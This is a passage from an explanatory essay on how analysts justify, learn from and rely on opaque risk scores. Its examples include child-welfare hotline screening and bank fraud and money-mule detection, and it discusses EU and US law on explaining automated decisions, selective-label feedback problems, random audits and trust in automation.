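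## The reasons an analyst owes to other people

Suppose the screener decides to send an investigator to the two brothers' home. The supervisor who has to approve the visit will want to know why, and so will the boys' mother. An auditor may ask months later, and if the mother takes the county to court, a judge may ask too. These people may want different kinds of reasons, and an opaque score makes some kinds hard to give.

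### Cause, motive and justification

The *cause* of a score is whatever in the data and the model produced it, such as three earlier referrals and a father's jail record. The analyst's *motive* is what actually led them to their decision. The *justification* is what makes the decision defensible to the person it affects. Sometimes one fact is all three. If three earlier reports of hungry children raised the score, persuaded the screener and are good grounds for a visit, the screener can give everyone the same explanation.

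Suppose a screener at a hotline that shows staff the score explains a decision by saying "the score was 19". This doesn't explain the cause, because the score is what needs explaining, but it may truthfully state the screener's motive. A screener who would have closed the referral at 9 and sent someone at 19 acted on the score, and saying so is more honest than listing other facts.

Whether a risk score justifies a decision depends on the decision. If a manager asks why the team visited one family before another, a well-tested ranking is a reasonable answer. It is a much weaker reason for taking a step that would do harm if the score were wrong. The imaginary bank's flags are right 17% of the time, so an analyst has ample reason to review a flagged account but very little reason to freeze it.

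Even a good statistical reason gives the mother nothing she can respond to. If the screener tells her that a neighbour reported the boys alone overnight, she can reply that their grandmother was there. But she can't dispute a risk score of 19 without knowing what went into it.

### Sincere reasons that changed nothing

A screener can decide a case on its risk score and only afterwards find reasons, even if those reasons are true and sincerely believed. Suppose the screener sees a score of 19, reads the file and writes that the family needs a visit because a teacher has twice seen the boys hungry and there have been three earlier referrals. If the score had been 9, the same screener might have noticed that the teacher saw no injuries and that all three referrals came to nothing, and closed the case just as sincerely.

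To find this out, someone would have to know how the screener would have decided the same case with a different score. The screener can't say, because they have already seen the score of 19. A supervisor or judge who compares the written reasons with the file will find them accurate. Questioning the screener may not help either, because the screener isn't lying.

Comparisons across many cases can at least show that the displayed score affects decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova estimated that in Allegheny County, each extra point displayed made an investigation about 1.1 percentage points more likely. If that held across the whole scale, showing a score of 19 instead of 9 would lead to about 11 more investigations per 100 families. An office that would otherwise have investigated 45 of those families would investigate 56. All 56 files could contain respectable reasons, so nobody reading them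 could tell which 11 families were investigated because of the higher score.

The actual cause of a decision matters even when the stated reasons are good. If the boys needed a visit, their mother has little ground to complain about how the screener reached that decision. But another family with the same facts and a lower score got no visit, and neither file records why. A good justification can also hide a bad cause. For example, a Dutch benefits reviewer could sincerely cite a missing document without knowing that the applicant's nationality had helped get the file selected for review.

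An office can more easily tell what motivated a decision if analysts record a provisional one before they see the score. If an analyst then changes "close" to "investigate" without any new facts, the score probably motivated the change. This takes little effort, but analysts who know a score is coming may think less hard about their first decision.

### What each person needs

| Who asks | What they have to decide | What they need | Whether an opaque score permits it |
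|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Whether to approve this decision | The facts that support it, and which of them the score had already used | Yes, if the analyst knows the list of inputs |
| Auditor | Whether the office treats similar cases alike | Records of scores, model versions, evidence and decisions across many cases | Largely, since patterns can appear without an explanation of any one score |
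| Court | Whether the decision was lawful | All the grounds, including how the score came about if the decision relied on it | Only if someone else can open the model and explain it |
| Person flagged | Whether the decision is wrong and worth contesting | The facts that counted, and what would have changed the result | Not from the analyst alone |

Some people get no reasons, such as bank customers reported on suspicion of money laundering. Banks generally may not tell them about the report, because a warning would give a launderer time to move the money. Only supervisors, auditors and courts can then catch a bad reason, so it matters more that they can see how the score came about.

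### Screening air passengers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has gone furthest on this, in a case about airline bookings. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking records to a national office, where software compares them with police databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel. When the software reports a match, an officer must review it by hand before passing it to the police or another authority.

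The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld this system on strict conditions. A match alone is not sufficient reason to act, and the officer may pass it on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. The authorities must give that review precedence over the software's result. Member states must also give officers clear, objective criteria for the review, and the office must keep records of it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court thought the system's suitability depended on this human check working properly, because the software produces so many false positives.

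An officer can do that job only if they know which criterion the passenger met. If the criterion were a one-way ticket bought for cash the day before, for example, the officer could look for an innocent explanation such as a funeral. With only a score, the officer would not know what kind of explanation to look for.

The CJEU held that the directive's requirement that criteria be "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It added that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had reported a match. The officer's review could then be pointless, and the passenger could lose the chance to challenge the match effectively in court.

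The ruling leaves some doubt about whether a fixed but opaque model is allowed. A regression trained once, approved and then left unchanged would probably escape the ban on self-learning systems, but the Court's worry about opacity would still apply if nobody could explain why the model had flagged a passenger.

The Court allowed authorities to withhold the criteria from passengers during the administrative stage, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine both, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. For a risk score, this means someone must be able to show a judge how it works.

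### When the score is itself the decision

In credit, the person who makes the decision often cannot explain the score behind it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

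The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. It allows them only where a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

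The CJEU wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The lender could not give her one either, because lenders generally don't have the information.

An analyst who nearly always follows an opaque score is in the same position as that lender. To be the one who decides, the analyst needs other evidence and the authority to reach a different answer, and has to use them. Analysts can do this even when the score is opaque. The Court didn't say how often people must depart from a score before the decision counts as theirs. European law doesn't bind Allegheny County, but supervisors there routinely overrode the tool, so they would have had a good claim to be deciding for themselves.

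### What a refused customer can ask

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so seeing it could only have added to her confusion.

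The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so a complete technical account could be too long to comply.

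The words "actually applied" make this a duty to explain what caused the score. An analyst's sincere justification won't satisfy it, and neither will a language model's plausible paragraph unless it matches how the model produced the score. The analyst at the phone company has to rely on whoever runs the model to meet this duty.

What-if statements are promising here because people can produce them without understanding the whole model. Anyone who can rerun it can change one fact and see the new score. In the earlier example of a payment from a new device to a new address, the merchant could tell the customer that the risk would halve if the address were not new.

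Explanations that tell a customer what would have changed her result also leave a good deal out. Dozens of changes might each have been enough, and the agency chooses which to mention. A customer who learns that she would have passed after two more years at her address may never find out about a debt the agency wrongly recorded under her name. To catch that kind of mistake, she needs to know which of her data the agency used.

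An agency can no longer refuse further explanation just by invoking trade secrets, as SCHUFA tried to do with OQ. If it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the customer's. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when a trade secret is involved.

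### The EU's AI Act

These GDPR rights apply to decisions that software makes alone, or effectively alone. The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for certain "high-risk" uses, also covers decisions in which an analyst plays a real part.

Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, people can ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the main elements is close to giving a justification. Explaining the system's role partly concerns motive, since the score may have started the inquiry, decided a close case or made no difference.

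An office can answer much of this even if the score is opaque. It can tell a family that a high score led to a review and that the reviewer then found undeclared income. The answer would be more reliable if analysts recorded provisional decisions before seeing the score. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. To do that, it would often need to include the cause of the score, which Article 86 does not clearly require.

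AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, asks whether Article 86 adds much if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The article applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide that right. It still adds something when an analyst has weighed the score against other evidence, because such a decision may not be "solely" automated and so may fall outside the GDPR right.

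Article 86 covers only some risk scores. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance counts a system as high-risk if it flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even when a human case handler then decides, and it also counts credit scores that an agency shares with lenders. But systems meant mainly to detect financial fraud or money laundering would ordinarily not count as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. A family that loses a benefit after a flag could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a customer whose bank freezes an account after a flag usually could not.

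It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Amendments published that July postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, left the dates of other obligations unchanged. Article 86 is not in the postponed part, so it appears to apply already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in that part, and they don't apply to the uses in question until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that Article 86 covers none of these systems before then, and a court may have to decide.

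Article 14 concerns the analyst more directly, and it also starts to apply to these uses on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard or override its output in any particular case.

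An opaque score could meet these requirements, because the article does not demand a full explanation of each one. Analysts would need to know what kinds of data the model uses, how often it is wrong and what the score means. A provider that told them as little as possible, for fear that people would game the score, would have trouble complying.

Some analysts will wait longer for these protections. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a grace period for types of system lawfully on the market before the new date, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with over-reliance that arises from design and context. For example, a provider that warns analysts not to trust a score too much can't stop their manager from questioning every override.

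### Credit refusals in the United States

Under American credit law, a lender can't explain a refusal by saying only that "the score was 19". Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, and it explicitly excludes failure to reach a qualifying score as a sufficient reason.

The official commentary on the regulation requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In that respect American law requires less than the CJEU does.

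The commentary also covers lenders that use both a score and an analyst. If the score led to the refusal, the reasons given must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an analyst then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the analyst actually reviewed. An analyst therefore can't explain a refusal by the model with a more acceptable reason found elsewhere in the file. But when the analyst makes the decision, the reasons only have to come from what the analyst reviewed, so an analyst could sincerely give reasons that had no effect on the decision and still comply.

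An analyst can write a lawful notice without understanding the model if the lender's software correctly identifies the main factors behind the score. If nobody can identify them, the lender can't lawfully use the score to refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this position in a 2022 circular, where it rejected the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

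### Whether human decisions are any clearer

Many people could not meet these standards for their own decisions. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and explained why they preferred it.

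A screener who explains a visit may be doing much the same. Defenders of opaque models can fairly complain that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet. They can even say that the model is easier to inspect than the screener. Its owner can rerun it on the same file as often as necessary, changing one fact each time, but a screener who has already read a family's file can't judge that family afresh.

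This is a good objection to treating human reasons as reliable reports of motive. But reasons also let other people test a decision. If the screener says that the boys' hunger was decisive, the supervisor can ask why the screener closed a report about another hungry child last week. The screener then has to point to a difference between the cases, reopen the earlier one or withdraw the reason. The answer can expose a bad justification even if it may be wrong about the screener's psychology. It also commits the screener to treating the next hungry child the same way.

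An employer can hold the screener responsible as well. A screener who expects hard questions has an incentive to find good grounds before deciding, and one who invents evidence can lose their job. Nobody can discipline a score, though the office that uses it can take responsibility for it. But the office can defend or correct a decision only if someone there can find out what went wrong.

A language model can also answer a supervisor's questions, perhaps more fluently than the screener, and its answers can point to facts worth checking. But it faces no consequences if an answer is false, and its answers may have no bearing on how it scores the next family. The office would have to test whether its scores were consistent with its answers.

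The case for human reasons depends on someone questioning the analyst. The CJEU required review criteria and records for the work of officers who review air passengers too, rather than simply trusting them. Supervisors who decide a case every few minutes, as the two observed in Allegheny County did, have little time to ask questions. The analyst also needs grounds beyond the score. If every answer comes back to "the score was 19", the analyst is taking responsibility for a judgement that nobody present can defend. Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes this more likely, because analysts never have to explain why they agreed with the score.

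## How analysts learn, or fail to learn, from outcomes

Years of reviewing flags may not make an analyst better at spotting the wrong ones. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear evidence that Allegheny County's experienced screeners handled faulty scores better than new ones did. Analysts who do screening work often don't find out about their mistakes, so they can't learn from them.

### When experience produces skill

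Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when a professional's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who judge well under pressure. They agreed that skill depends on two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough that what people can observe is a reliable sign of what will happen.
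- People get long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns have fairly good conditions for learning from outcomes. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, and the test then showed whether they were right. People can also learn from signs that are sometimes wrong, as a good poker player learns which bets are worth making despite losing many hands.

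People who don't get good feedback can become confident without becoming skilled. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People can also be skilled at only part of a job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging a company's unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud.

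For some decisions, such as approving personal loans, Kahneman and Klein recommend replacing human judgement with a formula. Few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak, but a formula can detect weak signs and weigh them the same way every time. This is a good argument for giving analysts a score. It also suggests that analysts are unlikely to beat the score at finding faint patterns in records, and would do better to look for strong evidence that the score does not use.

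### Why screening teaches so little

The Allegheny score predicts removal from home within two years. By then, a screener who handles five referrals a day will have dealt with about 2,500 more, and will hardly remember what a teacher said about two hungry brothers. Fraud analysts may learn outcomes sooner, but Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that these also arrive late, through investigations, customer disputes and the police.

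Analysts may also see few examples of what they are looking for. If ten analysts share the imaginary bank's 2,390 flags, each gets 239, of which about 40 correctly identify launderers. If one launderer in ten uses a fake charity, each analyst sees about four such cases among roughly 200 honest customers.

#### Outcomes that nobody sees

In many cases, analysts never learn the outcome. If the county sends an investigator to the brothers' home, it learns something about how they live, but if the screener closes the referral, nobody visits and the county may never find out whether the boys were safe. Researchers call this "selective labels" because an outcome, or label, exists only for the cases that someone chose to act on.

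The hidden mistakes differ from one office to another. Screeners at a child welfare hotline can find out that a visit was unnecessary, but seldom that a closed referral needed one. Fraud analysts at an online merchant see the outcome only of the payments they approve. If an approved payment was fraudulent, the cardholder complains, but an honest customer whose payment is refused may shop elsewhere. If people adjust only to the mistakes they hear about, screeners will close too many referrals and fraud analysts will refuse too many customers. When a child dies after a closed referral, however, the office does find out, and the death could push the whole office towards visiting everyone.

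*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases staff always clear never get an outcome, so nobody can measure how accurate people or models are on them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that, in simulations based on hotline screening, every method that learned from outcomes did worse once the outcomes of closed cases were hidden.

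Statistical corrections work best when the database contains everything that influenced the analyst's choice, but Allegheny's screeners also act on unrecorded information from callers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then offer only partial answers about how well an algorithm would perform. To get a single answer, researchers have to assume that the unrecorded information doesn't affect which outcomes are missing. The difficulty arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the office hopes to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

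#### Outcomes that the decision changes

Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He was often right, because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the infection himself. The feedback was clear, but he wrongly learned from it that his intuition was reliable.

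Screeners at a child welfare hotline can draw similarly mistaken conclusions from outcomes. Only the authorities can remove a child, so a family that gets a visit is at greater risk of removal than an equally troubled family that doesn't. One Allegheny worker told Kawakami and colleagues that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk that the score predicts. A screener who hears of a removal may take it as proof that the visit was necessary, even though the family might have managed without it.

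A visit can also reduce the danger to a child, which makes the original risk look lower than it was. Coston and colleagues studied this effect in more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, using two models that predicted whether someone would report the family again within six months. They trained a conventional model on all the calls and a second model only on calls that staff had closed, where no investigation could have changed the result. They tested how well each model identified children whom the authorities later removed from home.

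If the county had investigated only the half of calls that the conventional model rated riskiest, it would have missed nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, about as many as if it had picked calls at random. With the model trained on closed calls, it would have missed 27%. The conventional model had apparently learned to rate some of the most troubled families as low-risk because investigators had helped them and nobody reported them again. The test is imperfect because it could include only families that the county had investigated. A screener who judges by which families are reported again learns from the same misleading record, without a statistician to correct for the error.

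#### Looking for the launderers the model missed

In the bank example, the model flags 400 of 500 laundering accounts. The other 100 are among 97,610 accounts that nobody reviews, so analysts may come to believe that they catch nearly every launderer.

Suppose the bank checks 1,000 unflagged accounts at random. On average it will find 1,000 × 100 ÷ 97,610, or about one launderer. The chance that any one account is honest is 1 − 100 ÷ 97,610, so the chance that the bank finds no launderers is roughly that number to the power of 1,000, or 36%. At half an hour per account, the search would take one analyst about twelve weeks.

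Even finding nobody would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with up to about 290 missed launderers. The model would then be catching only 58% of launderers, not 80%.

### OCBC's search for money mules

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a system with this kind of blind spot. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A model built from decision trees scores customers on 280 facts about their transactions, accounts and contacts. TreeSHAP then picks out the ten facts with the largest effect on each score, and a language model turns them into a short narrative for the analyst.

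The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and a team of three analysts investigates about 100 of them. During the first month, the analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules. Under the bank's earlier system of fixed rules, they had confirmed 61%. The number of alerts also rose, from 211 a month to 302, which implies that confirmed mules roughly doubled from 129 to 269. (The totals are approximate, because 100 cases a week would come to about 400 a month.)

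#### What the 89% can show

The figure shows that the analysts spent much less of their time on cases they later dismissed. It is weaker evidence that 89% of the customers were mules, because the analysts had seen the score and its narrative before they decided. They told the researchers that the narratives let them judge quickly whether a prediction was plausible, but a wrong prediction can also be plausible, especially when a fluent narrative supports it.

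One published narrative describes it as suspicious that "the entity" had existed for more than 32 years, which might mean someone was misusing an established account. The language model had probably misread the customer's age, the most influential input to the scoring model. An analyst confirmed the case as a mule. The customer may well have been one, since the narrative also mentioned a surge in transactions, but the confirmation doesn't show that the analyst noticed the mistake.

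The new system probably did find mules more often than the rules, even if persuasion inflated the result. If the analysts confirmed every real mule and one in five of the honest customers they reviewed, a confirmation rate of 89% would mean that about 86% of the alerts were right. Persuasion could explain the whole rise from 61% only if the analysts confirmed at least 72% of the honest customers, which seems unlikely.

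The analysts also had a little evidence from outside the score. They said that flagged accounts with low transaction values could be watched for a few weeks, and that these accounts often showed suspicious activity in that time. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often, and they had no comparison group of similar unflagged accounts.

#### What it cannot show

The confirmation rate measures precision, so it doesn't reflect the mules that the model missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model caught 82% of mules in a test, but they calculated this from cases that analysts had reviewed. Nobody knows what share of all mules the bank catches. If it scores 25,000 cases in a week and only 0.5% of the unreviewed ones are mules, it misses about 125 while confirming 89, which means it catches fewer than half.

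The comparison with the old rules also has common weaknesses. It covers one month at one bank, nobody assigned cases to the two systems at random, and the 61% combines results from five reports.

#### Retraining on the analysts' decisions

OCBC adds the analysts' conclusions to the data it uses to retrain the model. The original training data already depended partly on such conclusions. It started with 2,176 records, 77% of them for mules, which the bank had labelled using police seizure orders or its investigators' findings. To make the mix more realistic, the developers added customers whom nobody had investigated and labelled them honest. If any of these customers were undetected mules, the model was trained to treat similar customers as safe.

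Retraining could strengthen both kinds of error. If the model overrates customers who open several accounts, and the narrative persuades analysts to confirm some honest ones as mules, the next model will learn from those wrong labels. It will score similar customers higher, and analysts will see more persuasive narratives about them. Mules whom the model underrates will stay out of the analysts' queue and may enter the new data as honest customers. The police orders offer some protection, because officers don't have to agree with the bank's score.

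Tests of the new model might not reveal any of this. If the bank measures the model against analysts' past decisions, and the model has influenced those decisions, it will perform well for the wrong reason. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which sets AI agents tasks on simulated company data, includes a similar trap. GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders and, as its instructions suggested, it learned from how the company had treated earlier couriers. The model it built ranked a labelled thief above another courier about 93% of the time. But the labels recorded what the company's software and staff had concluded, and the agent noted that they were not independent proof of intent.

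The bank could learn more by having people who hadn't seen the score confirm some of the cases. It could then retrain the model only on those cases and on police findings, though this would leave far fewer training examples.

### What Allegheny's screeners learned

The study by Kawakami and colleagues gives the closest view of what analysts learn from years of working with an opaque score. On two visits within two weeks, the researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and asked staff to think aloud as they decided. Interviews with all 13 averaged about 47 minutes.

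The staff remembered brief training, years earlier, on how to run the score, but few recalled being told which facts it used. They taught themselves by betting on scores before running the tool and by rerunning it with a relative left out. In one case, adding a father to the report of a mother with no history triggered an automatic recommendation to investigate. The screener attributed this to his children with other partners, whose families the agency knew well.

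These experiments taught them a fair amount about the model.

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | Right |
| Younger children raise the score | Largely right |
| More people on the report raise the score | Right for parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Partly right: records of substance abuse raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records no longer counted |
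| The type of allegation makes little or no difference (some staff) | Wrong since 2018 |

Staff were less sure about other factors. Some had noticed higher scores for poor families and for some racial groups, but could not tell whether the model used income and race or something correlated with them. One wondered whether a dead relative could affect a child's score.

The researchers say that staff often guessed the score correctly, though the study did not count how often. This isn't surprising, because the guessing game meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The score is perfectly regular because it comes from a fixed formula, and staff see the answer within seconds. But they don't learn from the game whether the score is right about a child.

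Being able to predict the score can help a screener notice software errors. A screener who expects an 18 and sees a 4 has reason to check whether the records were processed correctly. But if the software is working and the formula produces the wrong score for a family, a screener who predicts scores well will expect that wrong score and notice nothing odd. Long practice could then make the score feel more trustworthy simply because it has become familiar.

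#### Feedback that went nowhere

The staff received some information about their mistakes, but mostly about unnecessary investigations. One supervisor said that caseworkers sometimes complained about having to investigate families whom the supervisor had sent on only because of a high score. Caseworkers could not give similar feedback about families who were wrongly screened out, because nobody had visited them.

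Supervisors who overrode the high-risk protocol had to write down why, partly so that the people who maintained the tool could learn about possible errors. Staff said that they rarely heard back, and that when they did, they were usually told why the score was correct. One said that giving input "does not feel like a two-way street", and some stopped giving it. The maintainers may sometimes have been right about the score, but they were losing reports of facts that their data did not contain.

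Staff could also misjudge how the score affected them. One screener told the researchers that it had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that triggers the protocol. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it". People who don't notice that the score changed their decision can't learn whether the change was for the better.

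The study had 13 participants in a single office, so it can't show how common any of this is elsewhere. It also didn't follow up the cases to see whose judgement had been better.

### Checking cases at random

Random audits are the most direct remedy for selective labels. The office investigates a random sample of the cases it would otherwise have left alone, so the findings can be generalized to the rest of those cases.

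Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulate insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. If such an insurer wrongly believes a certain kind of claim is safe, it never investigates one and so never discovers its mistake. In the simulations, a model that learned this way could stay wrong however many claims the insurer investigated.

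One proposal is to choose claims for investigation at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted risk. A claim with a predicted risk of 40% would be eight times as likely to be investigated as one with 5%, but the lower-risk claim could still be chosen. In simulations, the model then learned the right pattern. However, the insurer catches less fraud today because some of its investigators are looking at claims that are probably honest.

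The bank could use the same idea to make its audits less wasteful. Suppose 60 of its 100 missed launderers are among the 5,000 unflagged accounts with the highest scores. Checking 1,000 of those at random would find about 12 launderers, while checking 1,000 from all unflagged accounts would find about one. The bank would still need to sample some lower-scoring accounts to learn about the other 40.

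Audits also have to be recent. Deng proves that a record of past audits cannot by itself guarantee that a score is safe to act on today. Two offices could have identical audit records even though every payment the software now approves is honest at one and fraudulent at the other. An office therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes and trust older audits less.

Deng simulated an audit scheme on three public sets of financial data to see how much work it would create. Assuming that fraud did not change, the scheme let software decide 67% to 84% of cases. People still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases, because they audited some of the software's decisions as well as making their own. By implication, audits alone accounted for 8 to 25 percentage points of that. If the office audited too few cases, it had to wait longer before it could let the software decide any, and if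 it audited too many, it lost the time that the software was supposed to save.

The burden of an audit also depends on how it affects people. A bank can examine an account without its owner noticing, but a merchant has to let through payments it would have refused. By Amarasinghe and colleagues' estimates, if half of those payments are fraudulent, accepting a $100 payment costs the merchant an average of $110 more than refusing it. At a hotline, an audit means sending an investigator to a family that seemed not to need one. In Allegheny County, auditing one in twenty closed referrals would add about 28 visits for every 1,000 referrals, and some families would find them frightening.

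Child welfare hotlines can use hospital records as a less intrusive way to learn about outcomes. Grimon and Mills used these records to see what happened to children whether or not anyone had visited them. A county could do this routinely if the law allowed it to link the records. It would miss any harm that did not lead to a hospital visit, but it would learn something about every closed referral.

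### Reviewing before seeing the score

Random audits are less useful if the auditor already knows what the model predicted. Kahneman and Klein describe how strongly an initial number can affect a later estimate. People first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 may give estimates as much as $35,000 higher than people first asked about $30,000. People also deny that the first number influenced them. A risk score is more informative than an arbitrary price, so analysts should often adjust their estimates towards it, but an analyst who has done so can't serve as an independent check on the score.

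OCBC could measure how the score and narrative affect analysts' decisions by hiding both for a random half of its alerts. If analysts confirmed 89% of alerts with this information and 80% without it, the bank would need about 250 alerts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is about five weeks of the team's work. The bank would also have to mix in some unflagged accounts, because analysts would otherwise know that every case was an alert and therefore had a high score.

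If the rate were lower without the narrative, the narrative might have misled analysts, or it might have pointed them to real evidence that they would otherwise have missed. To find out which, the bank would have to investigate the disputed cases more thoroughly or wait for later activity in the accounts. Meanwhile, the analysts would lose a tool that they say saves them effort.

This remedy takes less extra work at a hotline, because screeners already read the file before they run the score and would only have to record a provisional recommendation in between. Over a year, the county could compare the referrals where the score changed the screener's mind with those where it didn't, and see which decisions turned out better. The screener who believed that the score never had any effect could also see from the written record that it did.

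### Telling analysts how their cases turned out

People seem to learn little about an opaque adviser from practice without feedback. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received an algorithm's recommendations but no explicit feedback, and as a group they showed no sign of learning.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten of the studies told participants the correct answers in any experimental condition. The typical study lasted a single session of about 30 tasks, which is hardly enough to learn when an adviser is reliable.

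They compared each human–AI team with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the team did worse by about 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both, the team did better by about 0.30, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe, which would help explain why explanations alone did so little for the merchant's fraud analysts.

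This evidence is only suggestive because none of the 74 studies assigned some people to get feedback and others to get none, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers could also reveal the correct answer to each task immediately, which a hotline can't do.

Reporting single outcomes to screeners could mislead them. In the tests of the Allegheny model, about 45% of referrals with a score of 20 did not end in removal, so a screener who hears that one such child stayed at home learns almost nothing about whether the visit was wise. Totals are more informative. The county could tell a screener that 30 of the 200 referrals they closed last year came back within six months, compared with 20 of 200 for a colleague. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, and some families come back only because separated parents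 keep reporting each other. Managers who used such figures to rank staff would probably teach them to close fewer referrals, whether or not the children were in danger.

Offices could get around the delay by letting analysts practise on old cases. A bank might show them an account as it looked two years ago, ask for a decision and then immediately reveal what investigators later found. Each analyst could work through more confirmed launderers in a week than they would normally meet in a year. The practice cases should include a realistic share of honest customers, so that analysts don't learn to expect laundering everywhere. However, the bank could only use cases whose outcomes had been discovered, so analysts would practise on the kinds of launderer it already knows how to catch.

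## What trust is and how it changes in experiments

Analysts form an opinion of a risk score even when they seldom learn how their cases turned out. People use "trust" to mean both that opinion and acting on it, and an experiment that measures only one can mislead readers about the other.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so a screener who lets a risk score influence a decision is relying on it, whether or not they trust it.

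In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a tool shape their trust in it, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but circumstances often keep them from doing it. A busy fraud analyst may trust a tool but have no time to open it. The Allegheny staff who went along with a high score against their own judgement relied on it without trusting it. An office therefore can't tell how much its analysts trust a tool by counting how often they follow it.

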